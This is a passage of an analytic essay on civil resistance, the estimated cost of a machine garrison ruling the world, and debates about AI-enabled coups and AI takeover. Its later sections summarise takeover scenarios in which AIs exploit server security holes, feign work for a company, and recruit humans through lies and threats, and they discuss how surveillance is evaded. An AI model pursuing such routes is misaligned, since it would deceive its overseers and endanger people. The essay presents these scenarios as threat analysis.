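The village also shows what happens when machines replace labor. Landowners there began hiring combine harvesters, which took away much of the harvest work that the poor relied on. Groups of women who transplanted rice tried to boycott farmers who used the machines, but the boycott collapsed after some farmers threatened to bring in outside workers. The villagers' other methods could not bring the harvest work back.

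### The Ruhr in 1923

On January 11, 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, after Germany fell behind on reparations deliveries of coal and timber. The German government was too weak to fight, so it told officials, miners and railway workers not to cooperate. Ruhr coal output fell from about 97 million tonnes in 1922 to about 42 million in 1923. The occupiers brought in their own railway workers and expelled more than 100,000 people from the Ruhr, mostly officials, railway workers and their families. In March, French soldiers killed 13 workers at the Krupp factory in Essen, but the resistance continued.

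Passive resistance in the Ruhr ended because Germany ran out of ways to pay for it. Workers could refuse to dig coal for France because the government in Berlin, which France did not control, kept supporting them, largely with newly printed money. Printing that money made already severe inflation catastrophic. A dollar bought about 18,000 marks in January 1923 and around 100 million by September, when a new German government called off the campaign. In November the mine owners agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers, and in 1924 output recovered to about 94 million tonnes. Liberman's finding that the occupation made no significant profit applies to the months of passive resistance.

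France had won the contest over coal but did not keep the Ruhr. Its currency was falling, and Britain and the United States wanted a settlement. France accepted a new reparations plan in 1924, and its last troops left the Ruhr the next year. The resistance made the occupation more expensive and less popular abroad, though it is hard to say how much this contributed to the withdrawal.

The campaign depended on France needing miners to dig the coal it wanted and on money from unoccupied territory, neither of which the workers controlled. With automated mines, the occupiers could have ignored the miners. Workers without outside money can usually hold out only as long as their savings and food last, and if a conqueror held every country, nobody outside could pay them. If that conqueror needed the workers, it would still lose output during a strike and might have to choose between feeding them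 and losing them.

### Mass campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win self-determination. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. Parents, old people and cautious people can join a boycott or a march but rarely join a guerrilla band, so the average nonviolent campaign had about four times as many participants. Soldiers and police are also more likely to have friends or relatives in a large crowd, and may then refuse to shoot.

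Nonviolent resistance is less of a threat to a foreign occupier than to a home government. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolence had a large advantage over violence in campaigns against a government, but only a slight one in campaigns against occupation or for self-determination. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, but only four of 41 violent ones did. Nonviolence may work less well against occupiers partly because foreign soldiers have no relatives in the crowd. Occupiers have deliberately used this lack of ties. In 1968 the Soviet Union replaced some of its troops in Prague after Czechs had spent days arguing with them in Russian.

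There are other reasons to doubt that the 53 percent would carry over to a heavily watched population. The data cover only campaigns that had grown to at least 1,000 people, so a movement that police broke up after its first meeting doesn't count as a failure. Surveillance would mostly stop movements at that stage. Movements may also choose nonviolence where they already expect the ruler to give way. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for the ruler's strength and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but such controls can't capture everything an organizer knows.

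The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached about 65 percent in the 1990s and fell below 34 percent after 2010, according to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent over the same period. Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements, which had become smaller, relied more on marches than on strikes, and organized online, where governments can watch them. The success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to about 8 percent, which suggests that governments had become better at defeating opponents in general, or that the governments still in power were harder to remove.

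Lichbach argues that opponents who lose a peaceful tactic may turn to violence, but both success rates have fallen, and on these figures the violence would usually fail. It would still cause the occupier damage and lost output, and Myanmar's generals lost far more territory to the armed movement than they had to the strikes.

### What machines take away

Each form of resistance depends on something different, and automated enforcement would remove some of these conditions more easily than others.

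| Form of resistance | Depends mainly on | Machines could remove | Likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombings and ambushes | Secrecy, silent neighbors, weapons from outside | Much of the secrecy, and the human targets in the garrison | Attacks on property and on collaborators |
| Slow work and hidden goods | The ruler's need for labor, and the difficulty of measuring effort | The difficulty of measuring simple work | Poor effort in skilled work |
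| Strikes | The ruler's need for labor, and savings or outside money | The need for labor, in jobs that machines can do | Strikes in all other jobs |
| Mass protest and open defiance | Numbers, and soldiers' reluctance to shoot | The reluctance to shoot | The numbers, if people can still organize |

The reluctance of soldiers is the condition that armed robots would remove most completely. Iran's government needed men willing to fire on crowds in January 2026. A ruler with robots would not, but would still have to worry about whoever controlled the robots.

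Secrecy is harder to assess because people adapt. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance software always lags behind because it learns from past behavior, which people then change. Its examples include masks, coded language and a move from public posts to private chats. The paper concludes that better AI can't solve this problem, which seems too strong, because software that understands conversation would be much harder to fool than a list of banned words. It also leaves out how evasion limits a movement. A group that meets only in person and admits only old friends is hard to detect but also hard to join, so surveillance could keep movements too small to win even if everyone evaded it.

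When many people resist together, their numbers protect them even after the ruler has identified them, as happened with the women who defied Iran's dress code. Robots could make mass punishment possible, but a ruler who imprisons a tenth of the workforce loses the work those people did. This protection therefore depends partly on the ruler's need for labor. An AI that could do without human workers would lose only the cost of the prisons by imprisoning them, and strikes could not hurt it.

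A ruler can reduce its need for a particular population's labor without automation. In the late 1980s more than 100,000 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza worked in Israel, where they made up a large share of construction workers. During the uprising that began in 1987, many of them stayed home on strike days, which held up building work. In the 1990s Israel restricted their entry after a series of attacks and brought in workers from Romania, Thailand and other countries. By the end of the decade a Palestinian strike would have done much less harm to Israeli builders, and many Palestinian families had lost their main source of income.

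## Estimates of what a machine garrison would cost

No government has replaced a whole garrison with machines, so there is no record of what that costs, but robot and computing prices from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough estimate. The estimate here is for the extreme case in which one ruler controls all 8.2 billion people in the world, with 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants. The evidence for that ratio is thin, but it is the one planners know best.

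### The cost with people

At 20 enforcers per 1,000 people, the ruler would need 164 million enforcers. The world has about 20 million soldiers on active duty and at least as many police, so the ruler would need three or four times the present number of soldiers and police combined.

A machine garrison would save money only if it cost less than a human one. About 3.6 billion workers produce world output of about $120 trillion a year, or roughly $33,000 each. Moving 164 million of them from other jobs into a garrison for the whole planet would cost about $5.5 trillion a year, or 4.5 percent of output. The cost would be lower if the ruler recruited in poor countries, where workers produce less. Governments already spend about 2.5 percent of world output on their armed forces, so a human garrison of this size would be expensive but not impossible.

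### How many machines

A robot could cover much more of the week than a soldier if it didn't have to stop to charge. TechRadar's *UBTech strikes deal with China to assist at border crossings* describes a Chinese humanoid, the Walker S2, that changes its own battery in under three minutes. Its maker has a $37 million contract to supply robots for a crossing on the border with Vietnam, where they will help with patrols, logistics and directing travelers. Breakdowns will probably limit a robot's hours more than charging.

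Suppose a robot is on duty 112 hours a week, twice a soldier's 56. If it gets as much done in an hour as a person, one robot replaces two enforcers, and the ruler needs one for every 100 inhabitants. If it gets half as much done, it replaces one enforcer, and the ruler needs one for every 50 inhabitants. If it is also in the repair shop half the time, the ruler needs two robots per enforcer, or one for every 25 inhabitants.

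### What a robot costs

The best evidence on prices comes from Unitree, a Chinese company that claims to have shipped more humanoid robots than any other in 2025, because it had to publish its accounts to sell shares. Its humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan (about $24,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives revenue of 868 million yuan from more than 5,500 humanoids over the whole year, or about 158,000 yuan each, which roughly confirms that average.

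Unitree's shop page lists its smallest humanoid, the R1, at $4,500 plus shipping. Comparable foreign robots cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

None of these robots can do a police officer's job. The R1 is 123 centimeters tall and weighs about 29 kilograms, so it could not restrain an adult who resisted. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that universities and research institutes buy most of Unitree's humanoids. The company's four-legged robots do more practical work, inspecting substations, chemical plants and coal mines for Chinese state companies, which is similar to one of a garrison's jobs. They sold for an average of 38,600 yuan in 2022, or about $5,500.

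Prices have fallen quickly, from nearly 600,000 yuan per humanoid in 2023 to 260,700 in 2024 and 167,600 in 2025. Much of this drop came from selling smaller models, so it is a poor guide to what a full-sized robot will cost. But Unitree's gross margin is about 60 percent, so a typical $24,000 humanoid probably costs it around $10,000 to make. A ruler who owned the factory would pay closer to that.

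In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about what today's robots lack. Cotra thinks the main problem is software. If she is right, better AI could make bodies like the current ones useful, and $24,000 is a sensible middle estimate of a robot's price. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and that they use too much energy and break too easily. If he is right, a robot fit for garrison work may cost far more than that for a long time.

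No good public data exist on how long a humanoid lasts in daily use or what it costs to maintain, so the estimates rely on assumptions. The low case assumes that a robot lasts five years and that yearly upkeep, including power, costs 10 percent of its price. The middle case assumes four years and 25 percent, and the high case two years and 50 percent. The resulting yearly costs are $1,500, $12,000 and $130,000 per robot.

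Rental prices for security robots offer a crude check on these estimates. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a student project page, repeats a sales claim that patrol robots from the American company Knightscope cost $1 to $11 an hour to rent. Running one around the clock would cost about $8,800 to $96,000 a year, so the middle and high cases are at least in the right range. However, Knightscope's robots only watch and report, and sellers tend to quote favorable figures.

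### Watching one person for a year

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union observes that nobody wants to pay human officers to watch every public place. Software removes much of that expense. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) that people can now ask an AI plain-language questions about video footage and get answers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), worked out a price for the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame. A token is the unit in which AI companies charge for text and images, and he put the price at 10 cents per million. The calculation for one camera is:

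3.15 million frames a year × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens = $315

All 100 million cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. The United States has about 3.4 people per camera, so this is about $93 per person. A separate feed for every person on Earth would cost $315 per person a year, or $2.6 trillion in total, about 2.2 percent of world output.

An AI can process text for much less money than images. If a person writes, reads, says and hears 30,000 words a day, an AI could process them all as about 40,000 tokens a day, which would cost about $1.50 per person a year. Covering the whole world would cost $12 billion a year. A ruler who could record conversations could therefore monitor them for very little per person, and many people already carry microphones that the ruler would not have to buy.

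One frame every ten seconds may be too few, because someone can walk past a camera or hand over a package in less time. At one frame a second, the cost per feed rises to $3,150, and watching everyone would take more than a fifth of world output. Software that ignored frames in which nothing moved would reduce this cost.

Dwarkesh Patel also claims that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would bring $315 down to about $3 in two years. Even if that continued, a feed for everyone in the world would take about 26 quintillion tokens a year, more than 1,600 times Google's rate in October 2025, when it reported processing 1.3 quadrillion a month. Nobody could buy that much at today's prices without a huge expansion of data centers.

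In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses whether humanity might need extreme surveillance to survive some future invention. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and human officers review what it finds. He calculates that at a round $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. The figure shows what would be affordable and is not a forecast, but it falls between the $93 and $315 that follow from the American camera calculation.

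### Three totals

The low case uses a monitoring cost of $10 per person, which assumes American camera density and a tenth of today's price. The middle case uses $95, which assumes the same density at today's price, plus the cost of monitoring text. The high case assumes a separate video feed for each person.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 82 million | 164 million | 328 million |
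| Price of each | $5,000 | $24,000 | $130,000 |
| Yearly cost of each | $1,500 | $12,000 | $130,000 |
| All robots, per year | $0.12 trillion | $1.97 trillion | $42.6 trillion |
| Monitoring, per person | $10 | $95 | $315 |
| All monitoring, per year | $0.08 trillion | $0.78 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Total | $0.2 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $45 trillion |
| Share of world output | 0.2% | 2.3% | 38% |

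The high total is more than 200 times the low one, so the cost of a machine garrison is very uncertain. Nobody would pay the high total, because a human garrison would cost about an eighth as much. A ruler facing the high cost would keep human enforcers if it could trust them, and otherwise would have to give up on full control.

Even in the middle case, robots aren't cheaper than human labor everywhere. An assistant police officer in Xinjiang earned about 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, or under $9,000 a year, while the middle-case robot costs $12,000. In a poor country, such a robot wouldn't save on wages, so a ruler would buy it because it doesn't mutiny or sympathize with the crowd.

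The totals leave out the cameras, which add little. A $100 camera that lasts five years costs $20 a year, much less than the software that analyzes its video. The totals also leave out sabotage. If people destroyed a tenth of the robots each year, the middle-case total would rise by about $0.4 trillion.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and holding the others at their middle values, gives the following shares of world output.

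| Input | Range | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a robot | $5,000 to $130,000 | 1.0% to 9.5% |
| Enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants | 2.2 to 40 | 0.8% to 3.9% |
| Robots per enforcer replaced | 0.5 to 2 | 1.5% to 3.9% |
| Monitoring per person | $10 to $315 | 1.7% to 3.8% |
| Upkeep, as a share of price | 10% to 50% | 1.8% to 3.1% |
| Working life | 5 to 2 years | 2.1% to 3.1% |

The robot's price affects the total cost most. Working life seems to affect it least, but only because the range considered is two to five years. Lee describes a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Repairing an elbow is cheaper than buying a new robot, but a ruler who had to replace every $24,000 robot weekly would spend about $205 trillion a year, well over the whole world's output. The price is therefore worth discussing only if the robots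 are durable.

The U.S. Constabulary in postwar Germany had the lowest density in the table, 2.2 per 1,000. At that density the robots would cost about $0.2 trillion, and monitoring would make up nearly four-fifths of the total cost. If surveillance can stop a revolt from starting, as it might in a population that has already given up, most of the cost is in computing, where prices are falling fastest.

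### The cost of mistakes

These totals assume that the machines will correctly identify whom to stop. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the machines often won't, because of a problem they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people.

The problem is worst when opponents are rare. In their example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. If that means it misclassifies 1 percent of the threats and 1 percent of everyone else, it catches an average of 9.9 threats and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people. About one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a threat.

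One such scan of the whole world would flag 82 million innocent people. At an hour each, checking them all within a year would take only about 41,000 full-time reviewers. If the ruler ran the scan daily and it flagged different people each time, the checks would take about 15 million.

Punishing them would cost far more. Detaining 82 million people for a year would remove 1 percent of the population and roughly 1 percent of output, or $1.2 trillion. That is about six times the low estimate, not counting prisons. Detention could also make the ruler less safe. If more than one in 1,000 of the people wrongly detained became real opponents, each scan would create more opponents than it caught.

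### Whether better software reduces mistakes

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more computing power can't change this, because the arithmetic follows from the rarity of threats. That is true of a single check with a fixed error rate, but a ruler can check the flagged people again. Doctors face the same arithmetic when they screen healthy people for HIV, and they follow a positive result with a different kind of test.

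If a second check is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it clears 9,900 of the 10,000 innocent people. A third such check leaves about one still flagged. Together the three checks still catch about 9.7 of the ten threats, and the second and third cost almost nothing because they cover so few people.

Real checks share errors, though. A nurse who works nights travels at odd hours and meets many strangers, so her phone records, the street cameras and her bank records might all make her look suspicious. Suppose that a share *s* of the innocent people flagged by the first check look guilty to every later check as well. After *k* checks, the number still flagged is:

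innocent people flagged = 10,000 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.01^(k − 1))

| Checks | No shared errors | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 199 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

With 10 percent shared errors, a fourth or fifth check adds almost nothing. The ruler needs a different kind of information, such as an account from the nurse's supervisor. Police and informers have traditionally gathered this, but an AI could call the supervisor itself, and recent software might help most with such calls.

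If real opponents learn to look ordinary, so that each check catches only half of them, a single check finds five of the ten. Three checks that must all agree find about one, so the extra checks that protect innocent people also let more opponents go undetected.

The dilemma therefore remains, but in a weaker form than Anastasopoulos and Lian give it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while better information can reduce both. Better information helps less the more opponents resemble ordinary people, and they have good reason to blend in.

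The error rate people will accept probably depends on the stakes. Bostrom expects that if anyone could build a nuclear weapon and a few cities had already been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The single check in the example flags about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, and two independent checks flag about ten. But hardly anyone would accept even ten if the plotters only wanted to organize a strike.

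A ruler can also avoid some of the problem by waiting for a crime and then identifying the culprit, instead of predicting who will commit one. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect, and much worse at picking future troublemakers out of a crowd. Waiting would flag far fewer people but would not prevent the first attack. Iran's police enforced the headscarf law in roughly this way, and their difficulty was the large number of actual offenders.

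Two other problems in the paper come more from people than from software. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance, so the system learns from false data. A garrison without career officials would have less of this problem. Rulers also swing between harsh and lax thresholds, as China did when it dropped its COVID controls in late 2022. If Lichbach is right about inconsistency, a ruler might do better to keep one threshold, even a somewhat wrong one.

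### What else the robots could do

A robot on guard duty can't do other work, such as building houses. If each of the 164 million robots in the middle case could instead do the job of an average worker, it would produce about $33,000 a year, nearly three times the $12,000 it costs. The garrison's real cost would then be about $5.4 trillion a year in lost production, plus the monitoring, so by that measure robots would be no cheaper than people.

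Coe and Markowitz's reasoning about soldiers applies to robots only while robots are scarce. Once factories can make as many as anyone wants at $12,000 a year each, the ruler can make another robot for the building job, so putting one on guard duty costs just $12,000 a year.

Humanoid robots are very scarce now. Unitree sold 5,632 between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). At its 2025 rate, the company would need about 30,000 years to build the garrison's 164 million robots, or about 15 years if its output doubled every year. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot that works as well as a person to a fleet of 100 million to a billion. If each robot lasted four years, the garrison would need 41 million replacements a year. The world makes around 90 million cars and trucks a year, each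 far heavier than a humanoid, so a large industry could build that many robots, but today's robot makers could not.

A ruler would lose the most by using robots as guards early on, when it has few of them. Suppose robots can build more robots, and the fleet doubles every two years. After ten years, a robot put to work in a factory would have become 32 robots, while one posted at a checkpoint would still be one at best. Shortages of metal, chips or electricity would slow the doubling, but factory work would still add more robots than guard duty. The ruler is likely to have few robots just after a conquest, when resistance may be strongest.

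Cotra and Lee also discuss how many bodies an AI would need to keep an economy going without people. Cotra speaks of millions, mostly robots, and Lee thinks tens of millions of humans would still have to take part if machines couldn't do everything. Both numbers are well below the 164 million needed for a garrison. If an AI could run mines, factories and power plants with that many bodies, guarding humanity might take more robots than its whole economy.

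### Cheap compared with what

The middle estimate is about $335 a year for each person under occupation. Xinjiang's security budget was about $380 per person in 2017, so a machine garrison at current prices would cost about as much as the system China built mainly with police, guards and prisons. It would be far cheaper than a rich country's army: the American war in Iraq cost more than $3,000 per Iraqi in 2005.

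The same cost per person is a larger share of output in poorer territories. The estimated cost is 2.3 percent of average output per person worldwide, but it would have been about a sixth of Iraq's in 2005. At the low estimate of $25 per person, the cost would be a small share of output almost anywhere.

For a ruler who wants people's work, the gain could be many times the cost. Germany took about 37 percent of French output in 1941. A ruler who took the same share worldwide would collect about $44 trillion, 16 times the middle estimate of the garrison's cost. The garrison could therefore be cheap relative to the revenue, though far from free. Lost revenue is the larger risk. If the population worked 10 percent less than it could, output would fall by $12 trillion, more than four times the cost of the garrison.

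A ruler who doesn't need people's work gets no revenue from controlling them, only safety from what they might do. If such a ruler's own economy were ten times the size of the present one, the middle estimate would be 0.23 percent of its output, which the ruler might readily pay. The ruler could also spend far less by guarding only its own power plants, mines and factories and leaving the towns alone.

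## Arguments about an AI that rules by machine

The price of robots and computing doesn't determine whether the machines would obey, or whether an AI would want to govern people at all. No AI has ruled a population, so writers argue from coups, dictatorships, colonies and economic theory. Most of them discuss a human ruler who uses AI, and only some of their points apply to an AI that rules for itself. Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that it acts to bring it about.

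### Enforcers who need no persuading

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case that machines would free a ruler from needing supporters. They argue that every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems more capable than human experts could do all of these jobs, including the physical ones, and whoever directs the training of those systems could make them loyal to one person. A ruler with such a workforce would need nobody's consent and could later discard even the allies who helped in the coup.

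History supports the first premise. The other two are predictions about systems that don't exist yet. For the physical jobs, Davidson and his coauthors cite an estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour over its life and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them. The middle estimate of a machine garrison's cost implies about $2 an hour.

They also argue that a plotter would not have to automate a whole army, because coups have needed very little force. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to shoot each other, so in a crisis they mostly try to join the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station,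 announce that they have already won, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know how many of their comrades object.

These cases are little help in estimating how large a garrison a conqueror needs. The ten soldiers in Ghana took over a state whose police, courts and tax offices already worked, and most Ghanaians went on obeying those institutions. A conqueror has to make people obey a government they regard as foreign. Loyal robots would remove the risk of mutiny, but they wouldn't make the conquered people more willing to obey.

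Davidson gives another Ghanaian example that is closer to occupation. One of the country's military governments handed back power because so many parts of society had stopped cooperating with it, which is evidence that soldiers alone can't run a country. Davidson thinks powerful AI could change that outcome by replacing the people who stopped cooperating.

One objection is that designers choose how obedient the machines are. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. If that worked, robots could be harder to turn against the public than soldiers are. But they also argue that leaders have good reasons to demand obedience, that a war leaves little time for safeguards, and that people may not trust a robot to judge which orders are legal. An ambitious commander could also have AI advisers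 search for an argument that the robots would accept, such as a legal loophole that a human officer would reject. An argument that worked on one robot would probably work on every copy of it, so the commander would not have to win them over one at a time, as with human officers.

An AI that designed its own robots would have no generals or lawyers to get around. It would still have to give the robots the aims it intended, which human developers struggle to do with AI now.

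### Whether such a government could last

The economist Bryan Caplan writes about totalitarian rule rather than occupation, but two of his arguments apply to both. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he writes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, although they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. Most of it served to remake people into willing servants of the regime. If he is right, a ruler who wanted only obedience and tribute could be far less violent than Stalin or Mao. But both men had large parties of their own citizens to help them, and a foreign ruler would start without one.

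In a 2005 post on the economics blog Econlib, Caplan also argues that succession is why these regimes didn't last. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let its people resume fairly normal lives after Mao did. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. A totalitarian state that shares the world with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from foreigners or it will fall behind, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about a world government that would leave no foreigners to learn from.

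Bryan Caplan estimated on Econlib (2008) that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and there are too few cases for a better estimate. North Korea is hard for his theory to explain, since the same family has ruled it for three generations next to a much richer South Korea. Its survival suggests that a regime can last after falling behind if nobody invades.

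An AI ruler wouldn't die of old age. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites earlier work by Finnveden and others, who argue that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's aims indefinitely, though outsiders could still end this if the ruler controlled only one country. But an AI with rivals would still have a succession problem, because to keep up it would have to replace itself with better versions, which might not share its aims. Only an AI without rivals could safely stay as it was, so Caplan's point about world government seems to apply to machines as well.

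In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the long-term effects of AI, discussed the difficulty of preventing coups once the police and the army depend on AI. He also proposed a way to build trust in AI advisers that might work for automated police. Rival parties would each train or examine a system themselves, using methods that read the concepts inside a neural network to find out what it represents as true. If opponents who distrust each other got the same answer, a bystander would have reason to believe it. An opposition party could use this method to check whether police robots would carry out an illegal order.

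Shulman's proposal needs several groups with similar technical skill, but *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a single project might pull far ahead of the others. The proposal would also do little for an occupied country, because a conqueror has no reason to let the conquered inspect its robots.

### A ruler without a need for workers

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and coauthors, describes how people could lose control without a coup or conquest. Governments, markets and cultural institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes, purchases and military service. As AI supplies more of these, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want, even if no one plans this outcome. A population that lost its influence this way might never face a garrison, because the police would already belong to a state that no longer needed its citizens.

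In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a harsher version, unlikely but catastrophic, in which the danger comes from a small human elite. He argues that owners of capital have always needed workers, and that rich countries built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolution. An elite with capable AI and humanoid robots would lose these reasons to pay for public schools or a basic income. It might withdraw into isolated "palace households" and eventually see no reason for everyone else to exist, once machines could provide the same services with less energy.

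Carvalho also argues that if a few companies controlled the software that a country's hospitals, banks and power grid relied on, the companies, rather than workers, could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by switching it off. This would coerce the country without a garrison. It would work best against modern cities and badly against farmers who grow their own food, and it would damage whatever output the ruler hoped to collect.

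His last argument is that human skills may decline as AI improves. Studies of automation usually compare AI with a fixed level of human ability, but people may stop learning difficult things if machines do them better, and children may see fewer successful adults to imitate. The value of human labor could then fall faster than it would from improvements in AI alone, and people who could no longer do a job would lose the power to threaten to stop doing it.

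These are arguments, and economists disagree about their starting point. Carvalho discusses *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without ending work. If they are right, strikes would do less damage than now but would remain a threat.

The closest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. *AI-Enabled Coups* compares AI revenue with oil revenue, because governments that don't depend on taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Kuwait and Qatar, whose rulers need little tax or labor from their own citizens, give them free health care, schooling and well-paid government jobs. These rulers have few citizens to provide for and share a language, a religion and often family ties with them. Most of the labor comes from foreigners, whom the government can deport. A foreign conqueror would not have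 these ties to the people it ruled, and an AI might not have them to anyone.

An occupier that no longer needs people's labor is not threatened by strikes, but it also loses the most common reason for governing them, which is to take what they produce.

### While an AI still needs people

An AI could become able to defeat human armies well before it could do without human workers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how a takeover might begin. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems are no more intelligent than people and that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. The computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

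It is also more than the 164 million enforcers needed to garrison the whole world. But these copies would run on servers that people could unplug. Karnofsky suggests several ways around this. The AIs might find security holes in a company's servers and pursue their own plans there while appearing to work for the company. They might also recruit human allies with money, lies, threats or a promise of good treatment after the takeover. The allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, which the AIs could use as a base for building factories and weapons. The AIs' first helpers would then be collaborators, as in most empires.

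On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman suggests that an AI would use robots to hold territory late in a takeover. By the time it is piloting robots to shoot people or has taken control of territory, he points out, it must already have done many things it wasn't supposed to do. He pays more attention to cyberattacks, which it could carry out earlier and without robots.

One objection to Cold Takes is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems could keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power won't help if the AIs all have aims that differ from human aims and are willing to work together. That is true, but they might not be willing to. AIs from rival developers might have quite different aims, and one of them could gain a lot by exposing another's plans.

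Cotra and Lee discuss the point at which an AI could stop relying on people. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died, which means it would have to run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robot repair shops. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people it depends on.

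Suppose there are 30 million such workers, who with their families make up 100 million people. At 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling them would take 2 million enforcers, about the size of China's armed forces. The task would be harder in practice because these people live all over the world. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site to do the small part of the work that a machine can't.

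He expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest. Each remaining worker could then demand more. If 100 people run a mine, one striker reduces output by about 1 percent. If robots replace 99 of them, the last technician can stop the whole mine by staying home on a day when something jams. But the owner could pay that technician 20 times the old wage and still cut the total wage bill by four-fifths. An AI in the owner's position could probably buy the cooperation it needed for less than it would cost to compel it.

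Cotra worries about what happens as an AI needs fewer people. One that needs millions has to keep a large part of the world economy going, but one that needs only a few thousand could manage with people it had threatened or with willing defectors.

Lee also thinks that an AI could direct ordinary people a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. The people would wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what the AI told them, though he doubts that they would put up with it. An AI would have the strongest reason to occupy a population at this stage, when it still needed people's physical labor but not their expertise. It could also supervise the work closely, because it would give every instruction, watch through a camera and know how long each step should take.

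An AI that rules by machine might still depend on human expertise for some time. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Nobody has tested either claim. If Lee is right, an AI that killed or drove away a few thousand of the industry's experts could lose its supply of chips.

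Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, gives a median of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are informed judgments without a track record. The dependence could be brief on Cotra's forecast, while Lee's would give people decades to bargain, strike or switch the systems off.

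### Costs that remain when strikes don't matter

A self-sufficient AI would still have to guard the chip plants, power stations and robot factories that supplied its garrison. The middle cost estimate assumes that each robot lasts four years. If the robots' ages were evenly spread and an attack stopped all production, half of the force would be gone after two years. Guarding these sites may well be cheaper than patrolling towns, because a ruler can choose where to put its factories and keep people away from them.

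Distance gives less protection than it used to. In April 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a site in the Russian region of Tatarstan where Russia makes attack drones, more than 1,000 kilometers from the front. But Ukraine has a government, factories and allies. A population that the ruler had already disarmed and was watching closely would find such an attack much harder.

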